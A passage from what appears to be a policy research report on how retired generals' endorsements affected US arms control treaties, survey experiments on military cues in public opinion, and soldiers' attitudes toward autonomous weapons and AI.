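The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC support continues to grow* shows that seventeen retired commanders signed a letter supporting the chemical weapons treaty, including three former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs (Colin Powell, John Vessey and David Jones). They wrote that they had all trained troops for chemical warfare and recognised the "limited military utility" of the weapons. The United States was already committed to destroying its own stockpile, so they argued that the treaty "simply mandates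 that other countries follow our lead". A White House working group publicised the letter. The retired officers were therefore helping the president promote a policy that he and the Pentagon already supported, unlike the officers who had written about landmines and nuclear abolition.

The signatories disagreed about arms control in general, but they could all accept a ban on weapons that their own country was giving up. Zumwalt had fought SALT II, while Horner had joined the call for nuclear abolition. Jones and Norman Schwarzkopf had signed the letter for a landmine ban. Vessey signed the counter-letter defending self-destructing landmines three months after the chemical weapons vote.

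The test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the treaty would have made an existing halt permanent. Powell, Jones, William Crowe and John Shalikashvili, all former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed it. Henry Shelton, the chairman in 1999, also supported it, on condition that the government paid for a programme to keep the warheads reliable without tests and stood ready to leave the treaty if the programme failed.

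Whether that programme would work was mainly a question for weapons scientists, and the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories would not promise the Senate that it would. Six former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, urged senators to vote no. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, compared with 29 for the chemical weapons convention. The treaty's supporters needed at least 18 more votes, a large number for any group of generals to win over. The Republican leadership also gave them less than two weeks' notice of the vote.

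Both treaties had military endorsements, which suggests that the endorsements did not decide either vote. The biggest difference was that the chemical weapons ban covered weapons the United States no longer wanted, while the test ban would have limited what it could do to maintain weapons it meant to keep. Politics had changed too. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had signed the chemical weapons treaty, and the Republican leader in the Senate, Trent Lott, voted for it. Clinton had signed the test ban, and by the time of the 1999 vote the Senate had tried him after his impeachment.

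### New START

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. The serving chiefs backed it, as did seven former heads of Strategic Air Command or Strategic Command, who wrote to senators that July. The seven included Butler, as well as Habiger and Welch, who had both resisted deep cuts when Butler proposed them in the 1990s.

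The agreement between these men shows how much it mattered what they were asking for. Butler had the same rank and record as in 1996, but he now asked for a limited treaty that the Pentagon supported. Welch endorsed a limit well below the 2,500 warheads he had once called a firebreak, although the real cut was somewhat smaller because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The government had already reduced its deployed forces below 2,500 by 2010, which suggests that some commanders' views of what was safe followed policy as well as influencing it.

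Fifteen other retired generals and admirals made a practical case for the treaty in a letter that Inside Defense reported. They noted that the previous treaty had expired in December 2009 and that, for the first time in 15 years, no Americans were monitoring Russia's deployed arsenal on the ground. A senator who believed that nuclear weapons keep the peace could still accept that argument.

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on December 22, 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, so it would have failed if seven of those Republicans had voted no. The commanders were therefore decisive if they won over seven senators who would otherwise have opposed it, but the vote count is not enough to tell whether they did. Lamar Alexander, one of the 13, said that the treaty left the country with plenty of warheads and that Obama had committed $85 billion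 over ten years to making sure the weapons worked. The chiefs' support may have reassured Alexander on the first point, but the money was a concession from the president.

### Comparing the cases

The table also includes a 2004 letter in which 49 retired officers, including Crowe, asked President George W. Bush to postpone a missile defence system until the Pentagon had tested it properly. *Nearly Fifty Senior Retired Military Officers Seek NMD Postponement* (Gard, 2004) describes how an arms control group spent six months briefing retired officers before circulating the letter. Robert Gard, the retired general who had advised the landmine campaign, was its spokesman.

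| Case | Request | Retired officers who spoke | Serving chiefs | Division among military figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | Equal ceilings on launchers and bombers | Rowny, Zumwalt and a former chairman, all against | In favour, with reservations; Marine commandant against | Deep | No Senate vote |
| Nuclear abolition, 1996 | Deep cuts now, elimination eventually | Butler, Goodpaster and 61 others, in favour | Head of Strategic Command against radical cuts | Deep, even among former nuclear commanders | No plan to reach zero |
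| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Ban on weapons the US was already destroying | 17, including three former chairmen, in favour | In favour | Limited; leading opponents were civilians | Approved, 74–26 |
| Test ban, 1999 | Permanent end to nuclear tests | Four former chairmen, in favour | In favour, with conditions | Limited; leading opponents were civilians | Rejected, 48–51 |
| Missile defence, 2004 | Postpone deployment until after tests | 49, including a former chairman, in favour | No public opposition to deployment | 49 signatories against current policy | Deployment went ahead |
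| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, with inspections | Seven former nuclear commanders and 15 others, in favour | In favour | Limited | Approved, 71–26 |

The size of the request explains some of these results. Abolition was by far the largest request and failed, while the Senate approved two treaties that fitted existing American plans. But the officers who wrote about missile defence asked only for a delay, and Bush still refused. He had already ordered the deployment, and no treaty vote could have stopped him.

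Party control of the Senate does not by itself explain which treaties succeeded. Democrats had a majority in 1979 and 2010, and Republicans in 1997 and 1999, so each party presided over one success and one failure. Democratic presidents sought all four treaties, and each treaty needed Republican votes. The number of Republicans who voted in favour decided the three recorded votes. Military endorsements may give Republican senators political cover to support a treaty, but the test ban shows that many will not use it when their party leaders and former defence secretaries oppose the treaty.

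The advice of serving chiefs fits the pattern better. The chiefs supported both treaties that the Senate approved, and they did not publicly support abolition or the delay to missile defence. But they also supported the test ban and SALT II, which the Senate did not approve, so their support was not enough. It may still be necessary, but these cases cannot prove it, because no president sent the Senate a treaty that the chiefs opposed. Presidents tend to secure the chiefs' agreement first, often by promising money for weapons. This is a drawback for campaigners who want fewer weapons, and a letter from retired officers does not remove it.

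Retired officers seem to have been most useful when they reinforced a case that the president and the Joint Chiefs were already making. It is unclear how much they added. Records of senators' private reasons would help answer this, as would experiments that show voters the same treaty with and without military support. If Republican senators told their staff in 2010 that they could vote yes only because former nuclear commanders had publicly supported New START, the commanders deserve much of the credit for its ratification. If the senators were waiting for the money Obama offered to modernize the nuclear arsenal, the treaty would probably have passed without them.

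### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not conclude an agreement on those terms, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. That left the two largest nuclear powers with no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons.

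Retired commanders had fewer opportunities to influence that outcome than in 2010. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, and letting the treaty lapse did not require a Senate vote, so there were no undecided senators to persuade. American generals also could do little about Putin's decision to suspend it.

Some former commanders also came to favour larger forces. In October 2023 a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, whose members included John Hyten, who like Butler had headed Strategic Command, unanimously recommended preparing to put stored warheads back on missiles and bombers. The commission was mainly worried about China, which was expanding its arsenal quickly and had never been a party to New START. Butler had spoken five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, while Hyten was advising a country that expected to face two nuclear rivals of comparable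 strength.

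## Do voters and legislators believe soldiers about weapons?

A senator may have several reasons for supporting a treaty, so researchers cannot tell from voting records how much a general's endorsement mattered. Survey experiments can isolate its effect. Researchers divide participants at random, describe the same policy to all of them and tell only some what military leaders think of it. If support differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the military leaders' view. Much of this research is about Americans' views on sending troops abroad, so applying it to weapons requires some inference.

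### Opposition moves people more than support

*Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) uses a survey of 5,500 Americans that the polling company YouGov ran online between May 31 and July 28, 2012. YouGov matched the sample to the population on age, education, party and several other characteristics. Some participants read that senior military leaders favoured using force abroad, some read that they opposed it, and the rest read nothing about the leaders' views. Military opposition reduced public support by 7 percentage points, while endorsement raised it by 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). The effects were largest among Republicans.

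Golby, Feaver and Dropp later reported a series of experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018). They again found that senior officers' opposition to using force had more effect on public opinion than their support. They described this influence as an ability to "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions.

What this asymmetry means for a weapons ban depends on its cause. People may simply take warnings more seriously than approval, whatever the proposal. A ban is also a proposal, so the Joint Chiefs would cost it more support by opposing it than retired generals could win by endorsing it. On the 2012 figures, a ban that retired generals endorsed and the chiefs opposed would end up 4 points less popular than if everyone had kept quiet. (This assumes that the two effects add up and that the public gives both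 groups equal weight.)

Alternatively, people may listen most to officers who recommend restraint, because they expect soldiers to be more willing than civilians to use force. If so, a retired general who says the army can do without a weapon would have the larger effect, since that is a recommendation of restraint. The 2012 survey cannot separate these explanations, because every officer in it who opposed a proposal was also arguing against the use of force.

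Golby and colleagues also found that military opinion mattered mainly because it changed whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less because it changed whether they expected it to succeed. This is a little surprising, because officers know more than civilians about whether an operation will succeed, but have no special knowledge of whether it is right. Brookings' *Which military opinions to listen to* similarly argues that serving officers should insist on being heard on military questions, which do not include whether to take military action at all. If the finding holds for weapons, a general's support might help the moral case for a ban as well as the argument about need. But the researchers did not vary legitimacy directly, so something else that changed with it could explain the result.

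Voters seem to pay little attention to which general is speaking. Golby and Feaver commissioned two national surveys in 2019 and 2020 and described the results for Good Authority, a political science website. Nearly 60 percent of respondents either did not know whether Jim Mattis and David Petraeus were serving or retired, or had never heard of them. More than 80 percent did not recognise several other prominent officers. About 60 percent thought retired officers' views reflected those of serving troops closely or somewhat closely, as did almost 80 percent of civilians who followed military news. Many voters could therefore take a letter from retired generals as the view of the armed forces, even when the serving chiefs disagree.

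### Party loyalty

Experts persuade people more easily on subjects that do not divide the parties. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) reports nine survey experiments on subjects including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. The results ranged from subjects on which every message shifted opinion, even when it came from unnamed experts or experts associated with the other party, to subjects on which people responded only to messages that carried a party's name. A campaign for limits on autonomous weapons would therefore do better to recruit generals before the parties take opposing positions.

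Elections are the hardest test of military credibility, since most voters already favor a party. In October 2020 Golby and Feaver asked a control group of about 850 people whom they would vote for. Four other groups of similar size first read that most members of the military, or most retired admirals and generals, supported either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The statements made no significant difference overall, and partisans did not change their votes. Among independents, support for Biden was nearly 10 points higher when they read that the military backed him. A 2012 version found a similar effect for Barack Obama. Golby and Feaver think independents responded because they were surprised to hear of military support for a Democrat.

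Independents made up only about 12 percent of the sample, or roughly 100 people in each group. In groups that small, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap. The result is more believable because it appeared in two elections, and it fits the older finding that people give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Whether the endorsement came from the military in general or from retired officers made no difference.

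Party politics can also damage the trust that makes soldiers useful to a campaign. In another of their experiments, Democrats who read that the military was acting in a partisan Republican way lowered their ratings of its competence, ethics and honesty by 10 to 16 points. Republicans reacted similarly to a military that favoured Democrats. Taking a side on a controversial policy can also reduce trust, even outside an election. In experiments described in War on the Rocks, some participants learned that the military supported President Trump's border policy and others that it opposed it. Trust in the military fell by 8 to 11 points overall.

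### How much Americans trust the military

In June 2026, 61 percent of American adults had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military, according to Gallup (2026). Only small business scored higher, at 67 percent. Large technology companies scored 20 percent and Congress 9 percent. Gallup interviewed 1,001 people by telephone, and the poll had a margin of error of 4 points, with larger margins for results by party. Confidence in the military was 82 percent in 2003 and 2009, and 75 percent when Golby and colleagues ran their 2012 survey. It has been between 60 and 62 percent since 2023.

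| Group | Confidence in the military | Confidence in military veterans |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 61% | 70% |
| Republicans | 88% | 84% |
| Independents | 61% | 69% |
| Democrats | 42% | 61% |

*Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) reports the figures for veterans from the same poll. The gap between the parties is 46 points for the military and 23 for veterans. A campaign that needs to reach both parties may do better to introduce a speaker as a veteran than as a representative of the armed forces, although Gallup did not ask about retired generals separately. Among adults under 35, 45 percent had confidence in the military and 57 percent in veterans. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 72 and 79 percent.

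The partisan gap in trust in the military may not last. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* notes that Americans' confidence in institutions now varies with who holds power, so the gap could narrow under a Democratic president. For now, Republicans trust the military most, and Republican senators have also been less willing than Democrats to support arms control. The politicians a campaign most needs to win over therefore represent the voters most likely to listen to a general. But those voters may listen just as closely to serving chiefs who want the weapon. The polling covers only the United States, so it is weak evidence of how voters in Russia, India or Türkiye would respond to their own officers.

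### The speaker and the argument

An experiment on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons suggests that the choice of arguments in a general's letter matters a good deal. In August 2019, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons surveyed 1,219 Americans to test whether official criticism could turn them against the treaty, which the US government opposes (*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 2022).

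Three groups read government criticism of the treaty, each with a different reason. The security message said that the United States needed nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers. The norms message said that the ban would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the institutions message said that the ban had weak enforcement and verification. A fourth group read about opposition within a social group instead of the government.

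Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reproduced the results and calculated them separately for men and women. The table shows the percentage-point change in support for joining the treaty, compared with people who read no criticism.

| Message against the treaty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Institutions | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
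| Norms | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Social group | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Each figure for the whole sample has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the norms message may have had no effect. The figures for men and women are even less precise, and the original researchers had not planned that comparison. Among people who read no criticism, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men favoured joining, so women had more support to lose. The institutions message worked best on Democrats and the security message on Republicans.

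All the official messages came from the government, so the experiment does not show whether a general would have been more persuasive than a diplomat. One of the government's arguments had roughly twice the effect of another, but none of the messages did much to change people's wider opposition to nuclear weapons. A public majority for a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore shrink quickly once a government starts attacking the text, even if people still dislike the weapons.

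The results may also be out of date. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023), replying to the replication in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, wondered how the survey would turn out after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and nuclear threats.

### Testing political cover

*You and Whose Army?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes a national survey experiment in which Michael Kenwick and Sarah Maxey tested whether military advice gives a president political cover. Participants read a statement by an imaginary president about a possible counterterrorism raid. He said he was following the recommendation of his national security adviser, who was a general in some versions and a civilian in others. He then either decided against the raid or ordered it, and some participants also learned whether it had succeeded.

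In almost every version, significantly more people approved of the president when he cited the general, but the adviser's background made no difference after a clear success. After a failed raid, 38.6 percent of those who had read about a civilian adviser held the president responsible, compared with 25.8 percent of those who had read about a general. A larger share blamed the general (20.4 percent) than the civilian adviser (13.3 percent).

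The imaginary general in the experiment also helped a president who drew attention to a crisis and then decided against military action. A president who gives up a weapon is in a similar position, since he will be blamed if an enemy later exploits the gap. But the general was the president's own adviser, so the experiment suggests that a president benefits when his serving chiefs support him. It does not show that retired officers would protect a president whose chiefs disagree, as the landmine campaign needed them to in 1997.

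Kenwick and Maxey also examined 798 presidential addresses on military interventions from 1990 to 2013. George W. Bush mentioned military advice more often as American casualties rose early in the 2007 troop surge in Iraq, and less often once the surge appeared to be working. Presidents evidently believe citing military advice protects them politically.

A leader's own reputation can provide some of the same protection as a general's endorsement. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test the saying that only Nixon could go to China, and found that hawkish leaders were in a stronger domestic position than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy. A dovish president therefore has more to gain from a general's endorsement than a hawkish president does.

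### Persuading a senator

Voters know little about arms treaties. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Senators know more, but most also rely on someone else's judgement. Senator Lawton Chiles said of the SALT II treaty in 1979 that "you look around for somebody you can trust".

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, built a mathematical model of how that trust works. In the model a country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military while its rival spends *f*, and a politician values the outcome at

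(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, and the weight *g* is higher for hawks. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country spends 0.2 and a treaty would cut that to 0.1. The rival might comply or secretly keep spending 0.2.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
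|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Undecided senator (*g* = 0.80) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Hawkish specialist (*g* = 1.25) | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |

The president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, so the senator can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply. The specialist benefits from the treaty only if the rival complies, so the senator can safely vote for it if the specialist has seen the intelligence and endorses it. Without that endorsement, the senator should vote yes only if the probability of compliance seems higher than 25 percent.

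Specialists can also demand something in return for their support, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues show that the endorsement can remain credible even when everyone knows about the deal, provided the specialist is hawkish enough. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium and argue that dovish presidents have to make more of them.

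For historical evidence, they compare two pairs of treaties. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, although it had no verification system of its own. New START had similar terms and a new inspection system, but 26 senators voted against it. Military leaders supported both treaties, so their endorsement cannot explain the difference. The president's party probably explains much of it, though relations with Russia had also worsened after its 2008 invasion of Georgia.

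The other pair is Nixon's SALT I and Carter's SALT II. Carter had the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT II but still needed Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose judgement on defence other senators followed. Carter had asked for a real increase of 3 percent in the defence budget, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 percent. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent, but two weeks later the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification. For New START, Obama first sought the support of Jon Kyl, the Republican whip, and turned to Bob Corker when Kyl withdrew his support.

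Kreps and colleagues consider the Joint Chiefs' backing necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. Their model, however, includes neither the chiefs nor retired officers. If the reasoning extends to retired officers, the most useful are those more hawkish than the senators they want to persuade. Eugene Habiger and Larry Welch, who had resisted deep nuclear cuts in the 1990s, would then have been more convincing supporters of New START than Lee Butler, who had called for abolition. A campaign may also achieve more by sending such an officer to brief the specialist whom undecided senators follow than with a letter bearing fifty signatures.

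Four treaties are a small sample, and senators' public reasons may not be their real ones. Researchers have run experiments on politicians, but the best evidence concerns the influence of public opinion rather than soldiers. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes a study of British parliamentarians and of American and British government employees in policy roles. The researchers gave participants realistic scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

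Retired officers might therefore influence politicians indirectly, by persuading the public first. The effect on politicians would probably be smaller than the effect on the public, because an endorsement that moves public opinion by 3 points gives a minister little reason to act. *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) examines whether public opinion also sways the officials who advise leaders on using force. If it does, a campaign that wins over the public could also soften the advice of serving officers.

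### An experiment on autonomous weapons and AI

None of these experiments asked participants to respond to a soldier's view of autonomous weapons or advanced AI. Two recent ones test how far credibility extends beyond a speaker's own field. Espinoza (2025), in *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*, found that people expected less fraud in the 2024 American elections after reading that officials were recruiting veterans as election workers. Trust in veterans can evidently carry over to a civilian subject. But an election worker mainly needs to be honest, while someone who predicts how an AI system will behave also needs to understand it. *Credible Surrogates* (2026) reports that think-tank staff and human rights advocates argued effectively for foreign intervention. Soldiers may therefore have less of an advantage over civilian experts than campaigners assume,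 even on military subjects.

A direct test could describe a proposed binding instrument that would ban autonomous weapons. Participants would read one of seven versions:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| 1 | The proposal alone |
| 2 | The proposal and a campaigner's argument for it |
| 3 | The same argument, from retired generals |
| 4 | The same argument, from AI scientists |
| 5 | The Joint Chiefs' argument against the proposal |
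| 6 | Retired generals in favour, the Joint Chiefs against |
| 7 | Retired generals in favour, other retired generals against |

The difference between groups 2 and 3 would measure military credibility, since only the speaker changes. Comparing groups 5 and 6 would show whether retired officers can restore support for a ban after the chiefs have reduced it, and comparing groups 3 and 7 would show how much a counter-letter reduces support. To find out why opposition has more effect, half of group 3 could read that the generals "support a ban" and the other half that they "oppose the weapon".

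The main outcome would be the share of people who want their country to join the agreement, measured immediately and again two weeks later. Researchers could also ask whether a senator who voted for the agreement would be weak on defence, which would measure political cover separately from persuasion.

The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 11,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. To detect a 3-point difference, the size of the endorsement effect in 2012, they would need about 4,360 per group, or more than 30,000 in all. With 11,000 people, they could detect a difference between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions only if it were about 10 points or more.

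A second sample of 11,000 could read about a rule requiring companies to keep advanced AI systems under human control, in seven versions that match those in the table. If retired generals were more persuasive than campaigners on weapons but not on AI, their credibility would depend on the subject. If they were equally persuasive on both, the public would be trusting them beyond their military experience. The results for AI scientists would then show whether a campaign on loss of control needs generals.

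Researchers would need to study legislators separately. Weeks and Yarhi-Milo recruited members of Israel's parliament for *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies*, but researchers can never recruit legislators in the thousands. With 100 legislators in each group, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. It would miss the effect of an endorsement that shifted five votes in a hundred, although a shift of that size could decide whether the Senate approved a treaty.

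## Do soldiers want limits on autonomous weapons?

A campaign can benefit from the public's trust in soldiers only if it finds soldiers who agree with it. Surveys since 2013 show that many service members are wary of weapons that choose their own targets. But a soldier can distrust a weapon and still want the army to have it, and researchers have asked much more about trust than about bans.

### Polls of Americans

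In May 2013, a month after campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 55 percent opposed the trend towards using them in war and 26 percent favoured it. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that opposition was higher among people with military ties, at 73 percent for active-duty personnel, 63 percent for veterans and 62 percent for people with family in the forces.

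The active-duty figure is weak evidence. Only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would include about five. Even if YouGov had reached 25, the result would have moved by about ten points if two or three of them had answered differently.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. Carpenter found no significant difference between people who read about "killer robots" and people who read a more neutral term, but neither group read about any advantage of the weapons. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) describes the questions as leading and emotive. It cites a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition fell from 48 to 27 percent if the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

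*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) reports that protecting the troops was the most common reason Carpenter's respondents gave for favouring the weapons. Many who opposed the campaign for a ban said that only the military should make such decisions. Soldiers who want limits could have particular influence on both groups.

In a later YouGov poll, from November 2022, 37 percent of current and former US service members said it was morally acceptable for a military robot to decide whether to kill someone, compared with 21 percent of all American adults and 15 percent of people with relatives who had served. The two polls asked different questions, and neither result for service members is precise enough to show a trend, but campaigners who quote the 73 percent from 2013 ought to mention the later result too.

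### Cadets and senior officers

In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed a much larger military sample of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. They asked how willing the trainees would be to go into combat in a team with robots, and described four robots, each more independent than the one before.

Only 3.3 percent of the trainees were unwilling to serve with a robot if a human controlled all its functions. About 6 percent objected when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When it could decide to use force within a predefined area, using preprogrammed criteria, willingness fell to 51.7 percent. The fourth robot fitted common definitions of an autonomous weapon, and 41.9 percent of navy trainees, 48.2 percent of army trainees and 50 percent of air force trainees were unwilling to serve with it.

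About 47 percent of the trainees would refuse to deploy with the fourth robot if the three services are weighted by their numbers in the sample. Galliott and Wyatt conclude instead that a majority would refuse, and The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* repeated this. Almost all the trainees were between 18 and 24, and they had not yet commanded anyone. Some objected to arrangements that resemble weapons already in service, which suggests that they were reacting partly to the word "robot".

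The trainees' reasons are more useful to a campaign than the totals. More than 86 percent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control came next at 75.5 percent, while accountability was at 59.4 percent. Campaigners often put accountability first, but these future officers worried more about accuracy and safety.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed more experienced people. In October 2023 he recruited nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a war with a major rival and rated their trust in a new AI technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied the technology's features, including its purpose, its accuracy and who supervised it, to estimate how much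 each one affected trust.

*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's account of the results for the Modern War Institute, reports that trust fell sharply when the technology used lethal force autonomously. Trust rose when humans supervised the system, when it rarely misidentified targets and when its use complied with international law. A lack of oversight reduced trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting the same technology. The American public may be more easily swayed by what rivals are developing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent opposed developing AI weapons, but opinion shifted if respondents thought another country was working on them.

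Officers may support weapons they do not trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, compared four uses of AI with a baseline. Officers least trusted machines that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. But of the four uses, they most supported machines that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, and they supported this use more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they dislike. Or they may think an untrustworthy weapon is better than none against an enemy that has one.

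Lushenko's officers were volunteers at two colleges and do not represent the whole American military. When he repeated the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023, the cadets were more willing than the senior officers to accept a technology that misidentified targets, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. A campaign that recruits retired generals may therefore be drawing on a more cautious generation than the one that will use the weapons.

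### Arguments for limits

Soldiers who favour limits usually argue first that someone must be responsible for a strike. One of Lushenko's officers wanted accuracy above 95 percent for any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". A weapon that just met that standard would still choose the wrong target in 50 of every 1,000 strikes. A human can also refuse an unlawful order. In a poll of 818 active-duty Americans, UMass Amherst (2025) found that 80 percent recognised a duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them. An autonomous weapon would have no such duty, although its designers could build in some restrictions.

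Predictability is closer to officers' everyday concerns. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led some of the Pentagon's first large AI projects. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, he and Philip Reiner warn that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. Battlefields have all three problems, since smoke, damage and deception make the data worse and no test range can reproduce everything an enemy might try. Shanahan's background gives him reason to favor military AI, which makes his warning more credible, but the warning supports better testing at least as well as it supports a ban.

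Unpredictable weapons can also kill a force's own people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which rely heavily on automation to identify incoming threats, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. People operated the batteries, so the incidents also show that human supervisors won't always catch a machine's mistakes.

The escalation argument is that two opposing groups of autonomous weapons could turn a minor clash into a battle that neither government wanted. Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None*, has compared the danger to a stock market crash in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 62 percent of respondents placed AI that speeds up operations beyond human command among their top three military concerns, more than chose any other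 concern.

Witnesses raised the same worry at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026. They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If software proposes targets faster than staff can check them, an officer who approves each one may only be endorsing the software's choice, and a rule that requires only approval would then change little.

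The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, organised the hearing, and the five witnesses included staff from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists all five by their civilian posts. The commission did not introduce them by any military experience they may have had, although their argument was about how military staffs work under pressure, which retired operations officers know well.

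### Arguments against limits

On the day of the hearing, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave a speech on the same technology to an Air Force audience. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that he told them to assume that American formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems" and jammed. Caine said that the advantage would go to the side that could see, understand, decide and act first. The survey's respondents worried about this speed, but Caine saw it as a reason to adopt AI quickly.

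Caine described a threat and did not discuss a treaty. His warning could support limits that apply to everyone, since American troops would be safer if no enemy had weapons that hunted them. The warning supports building the weapons only if rivals would refuse or break an agreement, or if the best defence against autonomous weapons is more of them.

General Sir Richard Barrons, who led Britain's Joint Forces Command until 2016, said in 2017 that countries under pressure to use autonomous weapons would probably flout a ban. He was speaking after more than 100 technology leaders had called for one. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous weapon systems are "bound to come", warns former UK defence chief* quotes his remark that the global record of rules against the spread of weapons "isn't terrific". But Barrons also said that Britain would never choose full autonomy. If so, Britain would lose little by joining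 a ban, and his objection is that joining would not restrain anyone else.

Barrons also argued that machines could save soldiers' lives, and asked why an army would send a 19-year-old with a rifle into a house first when it could send a machine. This argument is more persuasive for robots than for autonomous weapons, because a soldier outside could steer the machine and decide whether it should shoot. The machine would need autonomy only if the walls or the enemy blocked the signal, or if the army had too few operators.

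Other retired officers expect machines to take over more of command. David Petraeus, a retired Army general and former CIA director, predicts AI "staff officers" and the first networks of cooperating autonomous systems by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Stassis's *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. Both views imply that keeping human control will bring greater disadvantages over time, but neither shows that armies should remove it.

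Admiral Brad Cooper, the serving head of US Central Command, has been firmer about present practice, saying that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The witnesses at the hearing, however, were worried about what happens before the final decision.

### The war in Ukraine

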